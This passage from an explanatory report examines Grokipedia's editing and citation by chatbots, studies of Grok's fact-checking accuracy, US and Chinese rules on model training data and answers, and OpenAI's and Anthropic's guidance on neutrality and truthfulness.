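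Grokipedia also does some things better than Wikipedia. Nineteen of its 100 most-cited websites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred its summary of one actress's career to Wikipedia's long sentence of film titles. Adair thinks it often adds content and context that Wikipedia lacks and can balance one-sided articles. He observes that his own Wikipedia biography contains no criticism of his work.

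Readers can propose changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. By early 2026, Grok was also the main author of the proposals, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Reviews stopped in late April, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026), which found no later decisions on the 34,519 pages with suggested edits that it examined. Grokipedia's page on SpaceX did not mention the company's stock market listing on 12 June, although several users had reported it. Before the halt, Grok had accepted 76.5% of factual corrections, typically within minutes. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

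Other companies' chatbots spread Grokipedia's text further. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by Ahrefs, a company that studies web searches, which in March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. Grokipedia's share is small by comparison, but xAI's choices can still affect answers from models it didn't train. If later developers collect those answers or Grokipedia's pages from the web, the same claims will also enter new training corpora.

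### Grok's verdicts on other people's claims

Users of X often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, from February to September 2025. For 100 of the posts, they compared the chatbots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok's bot agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

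Later figures from the same study are more favourable to Grok. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that, on 188 posts, a version of Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the three fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This difference is too small to show that Grok did worse than a person would have.

Two professional fact-checkers often rate the same post differently, and no chatbot can agree with both, so Grok's 58% agreement rate doesn't mean it was right 58% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached directly, rather than through X, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, which suggests that Grok's setting matters. The bot's standing instructions or the posts it read might explain the gap, but so might differences between versions of the model.

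Wack and Warren studied requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. They had Perplexity assess a sample of the same claims, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is some evidence that Grok wasn't just approving or rejecting whatever people asked about, but two models that search the same web can share mistakes. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users often had little to check the answers against.

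Their work also shows a slant in what fact-checkers publish. "True" and "Mostly true" verdicts make up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes, another fact-checking site. Fact-checkers have good reason to concentrate on falsehoods, but a model trained only on their articles could learn that a claim is probably false whenever somebody questions it.

X's rules create a similar imbalance. Its Community Notes programme lets users write notes about posts, and other users rate them. X shows ordinary readers notes that call a post misleading but never notes that confirm one, so they saw none of the 2,981 confirming notes that contributors wrote about posts in the study. The chatbot Grok may also be displacing the people who write notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports a study by Zhou and Hou in which the number of notes and contributors fell in the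 three months after Grok arrived.

### American rules for models the government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on which language models federal agencies may buy (Federal Register, 2025). Under its "truth-seeking" condition, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under its "ideological neutrality" condition, a model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

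The order contains no rule about which documents belong in a corpus. It lets vendors meet the neutrality condition by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so this part works more like a disclosure rule than a definition of truth.

The order's text shows how hard its two conditions are to separate. It counts the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI. Researchers dispute how to measure unconscious bias and how much it affects behaviour. A model that accurately summarised this dispute might satisfy the first condition, but an official who disliked the concept might think the summary broke the second.

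In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats the two conditions but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask which steps in pretraining and post-training affect factual accuracy, how system prompts handle contradictory information, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another country's rules. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

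A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) commits contractors to using reasonable methods to promote accuracy, including "curated data sources". It also requires them to give notice of changes to training data that are likely to affect factual accuracy or neutrality, to the extent that they know of the changes and can disclose them. The clause doesn't specify who should curate the sources or by what standard.

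The same clause forbids default answers that promote or disadvantage any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Read literally, this would stop a model from saying that the Earth is round, because some people hold the viewpoint that it is flat. The duty to be accurate presumably takes priority there, but the clause gives no rule for cases where the evidence is less clear. It also calls for "prompt-pair" tests, which compare a model's answers to matching questions about opposing sides. These tests can detect unequal treatment, but treating both sides equally is a mistake when the evidence favours one of them.

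According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, also proposed a revised clause on language models in June 2026. The clause covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical development.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy that would reach beyond government purchases. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the law against deceptive business practices to AI products. In passages quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate outputs, so a company that steers a model towards some other aim without adequate disclaimers is likely to deceive them. The proposal carries out another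 presidential order, which told the FTC to explain how federal law would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

### China's rules for training data and answers

China regulates both the training data and the answers of language models. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in China. Providers must take effective measures to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Their models' answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state or damage the country's image. An earlier draft would have required companies to guarantee the truthfulness of the data, but regulators dropped that requirement,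 perhaps because no company could verify billions of documents.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. A developer must sample each source before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. People must then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass. The developer must also ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

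The document lists 31 risks that make an item fail. Most concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct or the rights of individuals. Inaccuracy appears mainly as a risk for services with special safety needs, such as medical information, where content must not seriously contradict scientific common sense or "mainstream" understanding. A page that gives the wrong length for a river would normally pass. If Chinese law requires websites to block a report, that report may not enter the corpus, even if it is accurate. The rules can therefore leave gaps in a corpus even when every document in it is true.

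A model can't avoid difficult subjects by refusing to discuss them. The developer needs one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to give acceptable answers about the political system.

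| Rule | Requirements for data | Requirements for answers |
|---|---|---|
| US order, July 2025 | None directly | Truthful, open about uncertainty, no hidden partisan judgements |
| US budget office guidance, December 2025 | Agencies may ask how training affects factual accuracy | Agencies may ask for the results of bias tests |
| US Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | Curated sources, notice of important changes | Accurate, no favoured party or viewpoint by default |
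| FTC proposal, July 2026 | No list of acceptable sources | No undisclosed steering away from accuracy |
| Chinese measures and technical requirements, 2023–2024 | Sampling of sources, no legally blocked material, at least 96% of sampled items pass | Core socialist values, at least 90% of tested answers pass |

The American rules let companies decide what is accurate, at least until an official objects, while China's government specifies more of this in advance. Both countries' tests of political acceptability are more specific than their tests of truth.

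### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells the model to take an objective point of view by default. On a disputed question, the model should describe the significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each attention in proportion to its support. This resembles Wikipedia's rule of due weight, and like that rule it leaves someone to decide which sources are reliable. The document also tells the model to address factual errors clearly when the evidence is strong.

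Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that when a dispute is over values or ambiguous evidence, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so even if some people won't like the answer. The constitution also says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. Expert consensus is therefore evidence rather than the final standard, but this approach depends on Claude recognising when the experts are wrong.

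Both documents take effect mainly after pretraining. Anthropic, for instance, uses its constitution to produce training examples, so the text shapes Claude's weights as well as its instructions. Neither document lists which web pages the company dropped from its corpus or which sources it gave extra weight.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well models follow these rules. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as even-handed in 94% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89%. Anthropic designed the test, and a Claude model graded the answers. The test measured whether models treated both sides alike, not whether their claims were true.

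### The dispute over imposing a view

Defenders of intervention argue that an untouched corpus already imposes a view, and there is good evidence for this. State-scripted news affects models' answers about China, and post-training on human ratings moved earlier models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. The order of July 2025 also gives an example of a company's aims overriding accuracy, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings.

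People with opposite politics argue that training data needs correcting, but they would correct different things. Musk thinks the corpus reflects the bias of established media. The State Attorneys General (2026), in a reply to the FTC, argue that models "are not inherently unbiased" and that removing unlawful bias is "a feature, not a bug".

The FTC's proposal assumes that companies should aim for accuracy and that any hidden departure from it misleads consumers. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the American law firm ZwillGen, argues that this misunderstands how developers build models and what "accurate" means. The objection has force because pretraining fits a model to the frequencies in a corpus, and the model has no original truthful state for a company to suppress. Accuracy can also depend on the question, as with forecasts of hospital spending that reflect racial disparities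 in care.

Critics also worry about who would enforce such a standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the proposal would make the FTC "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", and argues that this violates the constitutional protection of free speech (EFF, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related argument against state governments. It considers how a model presents information to be an editorial decision, and it supports the FTC's criticism of state bills that would force companies to train models in a particular way or add commentary to their outputs.

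The defenders may be right that established media are biased, but that doesn't show that Grok's rewritten version is more accurate. Evidence of discrimination in old records likewise doesn't show that every adjustment for it is right, so each change needs its own support. Leaving the text as thousands of publishers wrote it also limits the influence of one rewriting model's mistakes, but this argument is weaker when the publishers share a slant or a government writes their articles.

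Openness would make it easier to tell a correction from an imposed view. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* arguing that Wikipedia's public edits and disputes make its bias "visible and contestable", while in machine-written reference works such choices are hidden inside a model. Grokipedia is a partial exception because, when it opened, each of its 496,058 articles with a Wikipedia notice included a public log of Grok's changes to the original text. Researchers could check a random sample of those changes against documents from outside both encyclopaedias and count how many removed errors and how many introduced them. Triedman and Mantzarlis couldn't collect the logs on their first attempt and left that work for later.
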